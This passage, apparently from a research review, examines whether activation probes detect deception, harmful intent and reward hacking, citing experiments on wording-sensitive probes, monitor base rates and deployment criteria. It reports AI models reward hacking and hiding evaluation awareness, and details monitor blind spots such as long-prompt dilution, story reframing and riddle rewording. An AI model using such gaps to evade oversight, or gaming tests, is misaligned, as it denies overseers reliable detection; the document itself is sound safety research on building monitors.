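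That may be right, and it fits Smith, Chughtai and Nanda's point that a prompt can change what a model believes. The training gives some independent support, since it kept the model's behaviour towards free users close to the original. But if a probe's failure to fire can count as evidence that the model was sincere, no result could show that the probe had missed a lie. Responses therefore have to be labelled as sincere or deceptive using other evidence, such as what the model does when it has a chance to promote Bird Labs.

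A model can also be sincere and harmful. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, reports that probes detected a hostile model in conflict with itself at least 95% of the time, but almost entirely missed a "fanatic" that treated similar hostility as helpful. If the fanatic believes what it says, it isn't lying, and a lie detector is right not to flag it. Catching the hostility requires a detector for a different concept.

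## Harmful intent as a test case

Detectors of harmful intent usually target the user's intent rather than the model's, and many are probes that predict whether a prompt is malicious. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), probes for harmful content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats resist jailbreaks about as well as fine-tuned language models do when each is set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. A probe can be useful in this way without detecting intent. Whether it detects intent depends on how it classifies prompts that look alike but differ in intent.

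### Words, requests and aims

A prompt can contain harmful words, such as "kill" or "poison". It can be a harmful request, meaning that a good answer would help somebody cause harm. The person who wrote it can also have a harmful aim. These often occur together, but any of them can occur without the others.

"How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" share most of their words, but the first is only about stopping a computer program. A student revising for a chemistry exam and a poisoner might both ask why arsenic is toxic, but with different aims.

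| Prompt | Harmful words | Harmful request | Harmful aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How can I kill a Python process?" | yes | no | no |
| "Why is arsenic toxic?", from a chemistry student | yes | no | no |
| "Why is arsenic toxic?", from a poisoner | yes | no | yes |
| A novelist asks for a working recipe for a poison | yes | yes | no |
| A poisoner asks for the same recipe | yes | yes | yes |
| A fraudster asks for a polite letter in which a bank requests customers' passwords | no | yes | yes |

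If the student and the poisoner type the same question after the same conversation, every feature has the same value for both, so no probe can tell them apart. Earlier messages sometimes reveal the poisoner's intent, but often they don't. Anthropic says that users' intentions are often ambiguous even in conversations about suicide, where they matter a great deal.

People who label prompts therefore need a policy, and policies differ. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) uses labels that mark a prompt as unsafe if a well-calibrated model should refuse it. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) label a conversation by whether it contains harmful content, although their title refers to intent. They instruct a language-model classifier for biology to count a hypothetical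 or academic question as harmful if the conversation would still enable real harm. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) treat two versions of a prompt as equivalent if a human reader would think they express the same intent.

A model should probably refuse the novelist's request for a recipe, so Tsatsos's labels would put it in the same class as the poisoner's, but a reader who believed the novelist would say the two prompts express different intents. Most experiments on "intent" use labels closer to Tsatsos's, so they test whether a probe can tell a harmful request from harmful words and provide little evidence about whether it can detect aims.

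### A probe that learned the wording

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025; later published in the Findings of ACL 2026) argue that probes for malicious prompts don't detect the harmful request itself. They trained the probes, which are simple classifiers, on the last-token activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes correctly classified more than 98% of new prompts from the datasets used in training.

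Wang and colleagues then trained probes on harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset and malicious prompts from one of two collections, and tested them on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful prompts. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 30.5%. Because every HarmBench prompt is harmful, accuracy here is the same as sensitivity, the share of harmful prompts that a probe detects.

A badly placed threshold is unlikely to fully explain this drop. The same probes flagged between 5% and 21% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, another unfamiliar dataset. For 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. Some probes may have learned to flag questions, because one of the malicious training collections consists of forbidden questions, while Alpaca contains mostly instructions. HarmBench's prompts are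 also mostly instructions, and probes trained on the forbidden questions caught at most 7.5% of them.

Next, Wang and colleagues compared the probes with a classifier that only counts words and short phrases (n-grams). Its accuracy on familiar data was 84–100%, and usually above 95%. This shows that the words were enough to solve the task, but not that the probes used them, because a probe that recognised harmful requests would also have scored well.

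The more informative experiment changed what the prompts requested but kept most of their wording. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in each malicious prompt with harmless ones, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They tested the probes on these cleaned prompts, then had GPT-4o reword them and tested again. The table gives results for probes trained on Alpaca and AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions.

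| Model | Accuracy on the original data | Cleaned prompts wrongly flagged | Cleaned prompts wrongly flagged after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

Wang and colleagues report that the Gemma probe's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4% on the cleaned prompts. These prompts are harmless, so the correct answer is "benign", and 24.4% accuracy means that the probe still classified about three quarters of them as harmful. Rewording the cleaned prompts restored accuracy to between 82.7% and 100% across AdvBench and HarmBench.

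The probe therefore put "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a bread" in the same class, but often put the bread prompt and a rewording of it in different classes. A probe for harmful requests should do the opposite. The equivalence classes this probe had learned were roughly prompts worded like the malicious dataset and prompts worded differently.

Wang and colleagues reworded the cleaned prompts but not the harmful ones. If rewording a harmful prompt also made the probe classify it as benign, the case would be nearly complete. The HarmBench results suggest this would happen, but they come from probes trained on different data.

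The probes were sensitive to vocabulary as well as phrasing. XSTest is a collection of prompts that includes safe ones with alarming words, such as the question about Python. The probes flagged 40–80% of its safe prompts.

Using other layers, other classifiers or models without instruction tuning made little difference, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the problem is inherent to probing. However, they kept using datasets in which wording and harm were correlated. Training on such data does not favor a probe that detects what is being requested over one that detects how the request is worded, whichever layer is used.

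Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers take this as evidence that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use what the models know. That may well be true, but the test used prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench in their original wording. Asking about the bread prompts would have better tested whether the models themselves rely on wording.

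### When the ranking reverses

*The Illusion of Intent* (ICML 2026) reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10 in several models. The paper's subtitle calls such probes "sophisticated keyword counters".

A detector that only counted the missing words would give every prompt about the same score, for an AUROC of about 0.5. An AUROC of 0.10 means the ranking was reversed, and flipping the scores would raise it to 0.90. So the activations still contained information that separated the two groups, but the probes ranked the groups in the wrong order.

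This can happen even if a probe doesn't detect intent. Suppose a probe's score is twice the number of alarming words minus the number of sentences. The subtraction adjusts for length, because longer prompts contain more alarming words by chance.

| | Alarming words | Sentences | Score | Score without the alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical malicious prompt | 4 | 3 | 5 | −3 |
| Typical harmless prompt | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

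Removing the words reverses the ranking, and the signal that remains is length. In the real experiment, the remaining signal could have been length, topic, a trace of the deletions or conceivably something related to intent. The result is good evidence that the probes depended heavily on the missing words, but it does not show what else they had learned. Reversing the scores would not repair such a probe, because the original scores rank inputs correctly when the words are present.

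Some studies report a statistic that would hide the reversal. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, uses an "effective AUROC", the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so 0.10 becomes 0.90. This is reasonable for testing whether a direction carries any information about harm, and the correction is mainly for methods that learn without labels, where the direction's sign is arbitrary. But it would mislead someone who wanted to know how a finished detector behaves.

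Deleting words can also make a harmful request harmless, which is a drawback in a test of probes. Removing "bomb" from "How to make a bomb" removes the danger, so even a perfect probe for harmful requests would stop flagging it. *The Illusion of Intent* includes a fairer comparison, between malicious and harmless prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent. Standard probes showed further weaknesses on these pairs. Probes trained on such pairs did substantially better in a preliminary pilot.

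### Probes that do better than word counts

Tsatsos's results also suggest that training on pairs helps. XSTest is designed to make keywords unhelpful, with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones that use the same kinds of alarming words. Tsatsos trained probes on the activations of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each test used a group of matching safe and unsafe prompts that the probe hadn't seen, such as those using a word with two meanings. The probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text, so the activations clearly helped.

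The advantage shrank when Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which has 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.84, compared with 0.64 for the text classifier. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of the toxic prompts, 29–42% of the benign ones that sound harmful, and at most 3% of a set of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. So they distinguished ordinary requests from alarming ones very well, but were much less reliable at identifying which alarming requests were harmful. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in OR-Bench's labels, which come from the benchmark's own moderation.

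Thresholds also transferred badly. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. A probe can therefore rank prompts moderately well and still miss most of the harmful ones in a new dataset. This may explain part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues found.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested probes against misleading wording in the related task of determining what an AI agent needs to handle a query. The probes classified each query by whether it requires outside information, whether it requires calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. On 920 ordinary queries, they got all three right 92–95% of the time, compared with 86% for the best text-only classifier.

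Another 220 queries contained wording that pointed to a wrong answer. One mentioned a report called "Current Stock" that listed 44 cables, then asked how many cables it listed. The title suggests looking up a live inventory, but the answer is in the query. Accuracy fell to 58–62% for the probes and 36–39% for classifiers based on word counts or sentence embeddings. The probes' lead grew from 6–9 percentage points to about 20 or more, so word counts can't explain all of their success. But the probes made many more mistakes than before, so the misleading words evidently affected them too.

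Even here, some of the labels depended on a policy. Choo and colleagues use a "Literal Verb Rule", which treats "find a hotel" as only a request for information, even if the user plans to book a room. The rule makes the labels consistent by basing them on the request rather than the user's aim.

Other researchers have had much better results with harmful prompts from new sources. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that linear probes were very good at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompt, and that SAEs did worse. Llorente-Saguer fitted a direction to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 12 small models. The directions had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 80% of harmful prompts with a 1% false-positive rate. The test data included XSTest's safe prompts and HarmBench, where Wang and colleagues' probes had done badly. *The Geometry of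 Harmful Intent* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.000 for separating harmful prompts from safe XSTest prompts in all six of its models.

Training data may explain some of the difference. Llorente-Saguer's harmful training examples were instructions from AdvBench, which resemble HarmBench's instructions more closely than questions do. Llorente-Saguer noticed that AdvBench prompts end with a full stop and Alpaca prompts usually don't, so a rule that checked only punctuation would have separated the two almost perfectly. Removing the final punctuation from every prompt solved that problem, but other differences between the datasets may be harder to see. All the harmful prompts in the test came from different collections than the harmless ones, and the safe prompts from XSTest appeared without their unsafe partners. A probe could therefore score well by recognising the style of a dataset. Tsatsos's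 AUROC of about 0.9 comes from a harder comparison, because both classes came from XSTest.

Llorente-Saguer rules out the possibility that a direction for harm really detects that the model is about to refuse, because the direction worked equally well in versions of the models from which other developers had removed the refusal mechanism. Another result makes it harder to say that there is a single feature for harmful intent. The direction found from the highest activations across a prompt was 73° from the one found from the last token alone, yet each still separated harmful from harmless prompts well when applied to the activations used to find the other.

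### Requiring more than one alarming passage

He and colleagues try to reduce a probe's dependence on keywords by changing how it combines evidence from different tokens. The probe scores each token as a conversation unfolds, but the labels apply to the whole conversation. Earlier methods gave most weight to the highest scores, so a few technical terms could make a harmless conversation look dangerous. He and colleagues first average the scores over windows of 16 tokens. During training, they average the eight highest window scores to get a score for the whole conversation. For harmless conversations, they also penalise large differences between the highest-scoring windows.

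Suppose a harmless conversation has one window that scores 8 and the rest score 0, while a harmful one has eight windows that each score 3. Ranking by the highest-scoring window would make the harmless conversation look more dangerous (8 against 3). Averaging the top eight windows instead gives 1 for the harmless conversation and 3 for the harmful one.

On conversations about biology, this raised the AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B from 0.974 to 0.982. AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, the range that matters most for a monitor, rose more, from 0.65 to 0.82.

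It is less clear that the new probe detects intent. He and colleagues tested it on 448 harmless prompts that contained sensitive biological terms in settings such as crossword clues and questions about word origins. Every probe and a fine-tuned language model did worse on these prompts than on the main biology tests. The new probe beat its predecessor by 1.5 percentage points of AUROC on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen. It correctly classified a novelist's question about names for fictional diseases as harmless, which its predecessor had flagged. But most of the probes flagged requests for advice on a computer game about spreading a disease.

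The mistake about the game is to be expected from a rule based on sustained evidence, because long conversations about the game contain many alarming passages. Long conversations between microbiologists do too, and He et al. report that performance still gets worse in professional discussions full of technical terms.

They also trained a probe on English conversations alone and tested it on other languages, where its AUROC was 0.997. A list of English keywords couldn't do that, but a detector for the topic of dangerous biology could, because translating a conversation doesn't change its topic. A probe can therefore detect more than vocabulary without detecting what the user is requesting.

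### Tests that separate intent from vocabulary

A test is informative when a vocabulary probe and a request probe would give different results on it. Held-out prompts from the training datasets don't distinguish the two probes if the harmful prompts have distinctive words. The tests in the table distinguish them better.

| Test | A probe for vocabulary | A probe for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
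| Similar words, different requests ("kill a process", "kill a person") | gives similar scores | separates them |
| A harmless request in the wording of the malicious data ("make a bread") | flags it | passes it |
| A harmful request in new words or another language | often misses it | flags it |
| Harmless text on a dangerous topic (a crossword clue, a game) | flags it | passes it |
| Comparison with word counts on misleading prompts | does about as badly | does clearly better |

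The pairs with similar words are the most useful, because a probe that fires on everything or on nothing can't distinguish them. But a probe could still learn to associate the word "person" with harm, and not "process", so the test pairs should use different words from the training pairs.

Holding out whole datasets also helps, since they may differ in ways that researchers haven't checked. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) evaluates probes on 13 datasets of malicious prompts, holding out each in turn and comparing all of them with the same pool of harmless prompts. David and colleagues trained probes on 29 datasets with about 168,000 prompts in total. On new prompts from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.998. When they held out a whole dataset, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe, so even very varied training data hadn't taught the probes a rule that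 fully generalized.

David and colleagues also measured the effect of ordinary typing errors. For one common type of probe, detection at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, although a language-model judge rated the user's intent as unchanged in about 95% of cases. The additional missed detections are invariance errors by their own criterion. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have hidden most of the decline in detection.

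Testing for a harmful aim requires a different kind of pair, in which the final request stays the same and the earlier conversation changes. For example, a user might describe either a grudge against a relative or the relative's prescriptions, then ask which common medicines are dangerous to combine. A probe for harmful aims should score these two conversations differently. If a probe for harmful requests scores them the same, whether that is an error depends on the policy used to label the data.

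## Which criterion a monitor needs

A policy for labelling prompts is an equivalence criterion, and anyone who builds a monitor has to choose one. AI companies increasingly want monitors that read activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now favours work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Developers can catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but this may work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Incident investigations also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A monitor labelled "deception" would help with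 both monitoring and investigations if it did detect deception.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic can argue that the label is neither true nor false:

1. To say that a feature represents a concept, one needs a rule for which inputs express the same concept.
2. The candidate rules (same activation, same meaning, same effect on the model, same human verdict) disagree about real inputs.
3. Nothing in the model or in language selects one of these rules.
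4. So "this feature represents deception" has no truth value until somebody chooses a rule.

The first step is hard to dispute, because without a rule nothing would count as an error. Experiments support the second step. In one study, for example, most of the SAE features activated on one concept and promoted another. The third step is the weakest, and most replies to the sceptic are objections to it.

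Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. People disagree about how tall an adult must be to count as tall, but an adult of 1.4 metres isn't tall by anybody's rule. Likewise, "climate change" is a bad label for a feature that is active on 97% of tokens, whichever rule one uses. The choice of rule matters only where different rules lead to different results, but that includes many of the cases a deception monitor would have to classify, such as misleading truths and lines spoken in character.

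### A catalogue of concepts

If a model had a fixed stock of simple concepts, each with its own direction, those directions would determine which criterion to use. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, examines this idea. The hypothesis assumes that all or nearly all the features a model uses are directions in its activations, and that each direction has a single meaning, which a person can understand without studying the rest of the model. Together, these assumptions imply that a large enough catalogue of features would describe the model completely, and that someone could check the model's safety by going through the catalogue.

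The essay accepts that many features are directions but doubts the stronger assumptions. It is unclear what would make a concept simple, since "dog" might be one concept or a compound of all the breeds, and "greyhound" might be a separate concept or a variation on "dog". Some directions may also have no meaning outside the model. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but a reader would have to know the program to understand the counter, because a list of the inputs that raise it would explain very little.

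A model may also do things for which it has no direction, like the chess program that plays discovered attacks without representing them. The essay calls this tacit representation, an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If deception were tacit in this sense, a complete catalogue could still have no entry for it.

These arguments count against concluding that a model is safe because nobody found a worrying feature in the catalogue. Looking for such features can still be useful, since many important concepts may well have directions.

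### Letting the model's use decide

A model can select a rule without having a complete stock of simple concepts. The essay adapts a remark of Wittgenstein's to propose that a feature's meaning is its use in the network. In its example, small Pythia models process sentences with relative clauses, and some SAE features seem to track whether a noun is singular or plural. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate these features most strongly would have missed this role, because those texts suggest something more specific.

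Suppose an internal state makes a model refuse a request for a bomb. Replacing that state with the one from a Serbian translation of the request changes nothing, but replacing it with the one from a request for a bread recipe removes the refusal. The model then treats the two bomb requests as the same and the bread request as different, whether or not any researcher looks. This would also meet Harding's condition that the model use the information. Researchers may be able to look for such uses systematically. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports the preliminary result that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

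This is a good answer to the sceptic's third premise wherever a state has one clear use. But one direction may have different uses in different calculations, as the features in Pythia apparently do, and each use would then select a different rule.

A monitor can also fail because the model treats inputs the same way when its developers want to separate them. For example, if a model refuses every conversation about poison, a monitor that accurately reads its refusal state still can't distinguish a chemistry student from someone who wants a recipe for poison.

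### Letting the purpose decide

Somebody could answer the sceptic by accepting that people choose the rule for when different inputs express the same concept, but denying that the choice is arbitrary. A shopkeeper has good reason to treat two £10 notes as the same, while a detective tracing serial numbers has good reason to treat them as different. Once people have chosen a rule, facts about the model determine whether the claim that a feature represents a concept is true.

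*Use and usability* takes roughly this view of representation in general. It declines to pick one definition, because different definitions serve different research projects. It also notes that usefulness depends on the task. A rat looking for food in a maze has little use for the texture of the walls, but the texture becomes useful if the rat wants to climb out.

Google DeepMind has gone as far as writing its purpose down in numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini. They chose each probe's threshold by minimising a weighted average of its error rates on several datasets:

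loss = Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The weight w is 5 for missed attacks, 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Flagging an extra 1% of the prompts in an ordinary dataset therefore counts as much as missing an extra 10% of the attacks in another. The weight for security questions is low because flagging some of them was considered acceptable.

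The weights specify how much each error matters, but not what counts as an error. Kramár and colleagues relied on cybersecurity experts to label requests for that purpose. The instruction "catch deception" is even less complete, because two teams could both follow it and still label every true but misleading statement differently. A purpose therefore selects a criterion only after somebody has worked out in detail how it applies to the difficult cases.

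### Can a monitor do without a claim about representation?

A bank needs to know how often its fraud detector is right, but not whether the detector represents fraud. On this view, a monitor only has to make reliable predictions, so its users can ignore the sceptic. The approach fits a wider change in the field. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe how their team at Google DeepMind turned from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving problems directly and measuring progress by experiment.

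There is evidence that choosing detectors by their meaning isn't the best way to predict harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked individual neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, people spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's production system, which includes linear probes. None of their attacks got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's. This also supports the claim, because obtaining the result didn't require establishing what the probes represent.

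Researchers measure prediction on cases they already have, but a monitor has to work on new ones. Kramár and colleagues tested how well probes work on new cases by training them on some kinds of prompt and evaluating them on others. The table compares a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the more complex probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to look for attacks.

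| | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short requests | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Requests that turn malicious over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Requests with known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| **Harmless prompts flagged** | | | |
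| Short questions about security | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The linear probe missed about one attack in seven on short requests but nearly all of them on very long prompts, so testing it only on short requests would have been misleading. It failed on long prompts because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a prompt of 900,000 tokens contains a harmful request of 100 tokens that each score 10, while every other token scores −1. The average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using the highest token score instead causes the kind of false alarm that He and colleagues were trying to avoid. One probe of this kind missed none of the long attacks but flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts. The selected probe averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

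To build these tests, Kramár and colleagues had to decide which new prompts counted as the same as the old ones. They counted a harmful request as unchanged when they put it before, after or between large amounts of code. For the stories, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a narrative. This could make a malicious request harmless, so they used another automated check to confirm that the model's answer was harmful. Their criterion for the stories was therefore the harm the answer could do, whatever the prompt said.

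Anyone who relies on prediction alone still needs an equivalence criterion to choose the test set. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues argue that a method is useful in practice only if it works on data unlike its training data. On the nine tasks they published, a GPT-5.2 monitor falls short on such data, and probes and simple word-frequency methods often do better. *balancing rigor and utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's approach, criticizes it for not explaining how a researcher would notice that a test has stopped tracking the real goal.

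A well-supported claim about representation could help a monitor's owner judge whether the monitor will work on new kinds of lie. If swapping a state between very different kinds of lie has the same effect on a model, that is a reason to expect a monitor of that state to work on another kind. A record of past predictions, such as a high score on one dataset, doesn't provide that reason. The claim about representation still has to pass its own tests.

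### One deceptive conversation in 10,000

New kinds of case matter even more when deception is rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of deceptive conversations, which is its recall (another name for sensitivity), and flags 1% of honest ones. Let π be the share of conversations that are deceptive, r the recall and a the false-alarm rate. The share of flags that are correct is

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

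If a monitor flags 95% of deceptive conversations and 1% of the rest, and one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive, the share of its flags that are correct is 0.000095 / (0.000095 + 0.009999), or about 0.9%. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 non-deceptive conversations.

Now suppose half the deceptive conversations are of a kind absent from the monitor's training data, and the monitor detects only 20% of these. Its overall recall is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5%. The table gives the expected results for a million conversations.

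| | All cases of a familiar kind | Half the cases of a new kind |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive conversations | 100 | 100 |
| Deceptive conversations caught | 95 | 57.5 |
| Deceptive conversations missed | 5 | 42.5 |
| False alarms | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Total flags | 10,094 | 10,056.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.94% | 0.57% |
| Flags to read for each case found | 106 | 175 |

The monitor misses more than eight times as many cases, but the number of flags falls by only 0.4%. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 100 between one million conversations and the next, so nobody could notice a drop of 37.5 flags. A team that read every flag would see fewer confirmed cases, but it would also see fewer if the model had become more honest.

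Whether the monitor has this problem depends partly on the criterion. Suppose the new cases are misleading truths. A team that counts only lies as deception would count 50 deceptive conversations and find that the monitor caught 47.5 of them, a recall of 95%. A team that also counts misleading truths would put the recall at 57.5% for the same monitor and the same flags.

A second classifier can remove many of the false alarms. In Anthropic's system, conversations that the first stage flags go to a stronger classifier, so the first stage can flag more conversations. Suppose the stronger classifier also flags 95% of the deceptive conversations that reach it and 1% of the honest ones. In the familiar case, about 90 correct flags and 100 false alarms would remain, so 47% of flags would be correct. With the new kind of deception, the figure would be 35%, and the 42.5 missed conversations would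 never reach the stronger classifier. These figures are optimistic, because a conversation that one classifier gets wrong is more likely to be misclassified by another.

Kramár and colleagues instead use the probe to classify clear cases and a language model to classify uncertain ones. Sending about 8% of prompts to the language model gave a lower error than using either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. An unfamiliar attack that the probe scores very low wouldn't reach the language model.

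Anthropic's complete system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial, or 500 conversations in a million. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, at most 100 of those 500 flags, or 20%, could be correct. That might be acceptable when a flag only takes up a reviewer's time, but less so when it blocks a user.

### Reward hacking

A monitor is easier to check when the concept it detects is closely tied to what a model does. One example is reward hacking, where a model takes a shortcut to a high score instead of doing the task, such as finding the answer key.

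*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts by three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common tests for agents. Goodfire took a difference of means from simple, artificial code examples and found a direction that accompanied the hacking. Probes for this direction caught cases that language models missed when reading the agents' written reasoning, and they worked well beyond their training data.

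Monitoring for reward hacking would produce far more reliable flags than monitoring for deception because hacking is much more common. With 95% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, 99% of a monitor's flags would be correct for a behavior that occurs half the time, compared with 0.9% for the rare deception. That advantage would disappear if developers made reward hacking rare.

The concept of hacking is also less clear than the answer-key example suggests. According to Goodfire, the hacking includes copying solutions from memory, reasoning about hidden tests and recognising that the task is an evaluation. A reviewer can check whether a solution is copied, but it is less obvious that a model cheats when it notices it is being tested. A reviewer who excluded these cases might report a lower rate of hacking.

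Goodfire looked at the internet texts that activate the signal most to argue that it is a real concept and not an accidental correlation. One text describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information in images, so the signal evidently isn't limited to code. But these texts are about gaming a measure, so the signal might also flag an honest model that is summarising an article about cheating. A test of whether the signal distinguishes cheating from writing about cheating should include such summaries.

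When the cheating is obvious, a probe may also be unnecessary. In *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small model learned to exploit a bug in the program that marked its arithmetic. Probes detected this almost perfectly, but so did simple checks of the output, since the model copied a number from the question. The model never developed subtler hacks. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* studied agents in a simulated household and an online shop that both offered ways to cheat, and concluded that activations alone are not enough to prevent reward hacking. A monitor also needs information about the agent's situation, including whether it offers a way to cheat.

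### Criteria and tests for three uses

A monitor can suggest cases for people to review, block requests, or support a claim that a model is safe. Each use calls for a different criterion and different tests.

| Use | Criterion | Invariance tests to report | Discrimination tests to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding candidates for review | Reviewers would give the same verdict | Share of confirmed cases that the monitor still flags after rewording | Share of flags that reviewers confirm, with their kappa |
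| Blocking a request | A written policy gives the same verdict | Miss rates at the chosen threshold for rewordings, translations, long prompts, long conversations and jailbreaks | False alarms on ordinary traffic and, separately, on harmless requests with alarming words |
| Supporting a safety claim | The inputs involve the same kind of deception, and the state has the same effect on the model | Miss rate for each kind of deception, including kinds absent from training; swaps of the state between kinds | False alarms on honest mistakes, role-play and true denials; the same swaps in a copy with random weights |

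Review tolerates more errors than any other use, because a person checks each flag before anyone acts on it. The monitor needn't find every case, and a reviewer can correct a bad label. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to find cases where Claude believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, then corroborated the findings by other methods. The main limit is the reviewers' time. Goodfire mentions an Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. A false-alarm rate of 1% would have produced nearly five million flags, so a team would read only the highest-scoring cases. It should report how many it confirmed.

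Blocking affects users immediately, so the policy has to be explicit about requests that merely sound dangerous. Kramár and colleagues test their probes on questions such as how attackers carried out the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these questions and 0.7% of ordinary prompts, a difference that a single false-alarm rate would hide. Attackers will also look for inputs that the policy treats as equivalent to a prohibited request but the monitor does not. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of a riddle that asks for "winter's breath" when the answer is hydrochloric acid. A classifier that saw only the model's reply would classify that reply as harmless, which is one reason Anthropic's newer classifiers evaluate the reply together with the request. Invariance tests for blocking should therefore include both ordinary paraphrases and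 rewordings by people trying to get past the monitor.

A safety claim is the most demanding use because it covers cases that nobody has seen. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers should be able to make about models that might undermine human control, including that the developer would detect subversive reasoning. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) breaks down the claims about monitors further. Monitors must cover every setting in which a company uses its models internally, be able to detect a model that goes rogue there, and be trustworthy themselves. A monitor with excellent recall does little to support a safety claim if some agents run without it.

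Evidence that the model uses the monitored state matters more here than for review or blocking, because it gives some reason to expect the monitor to work on unfamiliar cases. The possibility of tacit deception also matters more, because the monitor would miss a model that deceives without any such state. A lack of alerts is therefore reassuring only if deception would have activated the state.

Testing can put an upper limit on a monitor's miss rate, but only for cases like those tested. If a monitor catches all of n independent test cases, one can be 95% confident that its miss rate for similar cases is below about 3/n. Catching 300 out of 300 staged lies would support a miss rate below 1% for similar lies. It would give no limit for misleading truths, or for lies that a model tells only when it detects no sign of testing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that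 models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.
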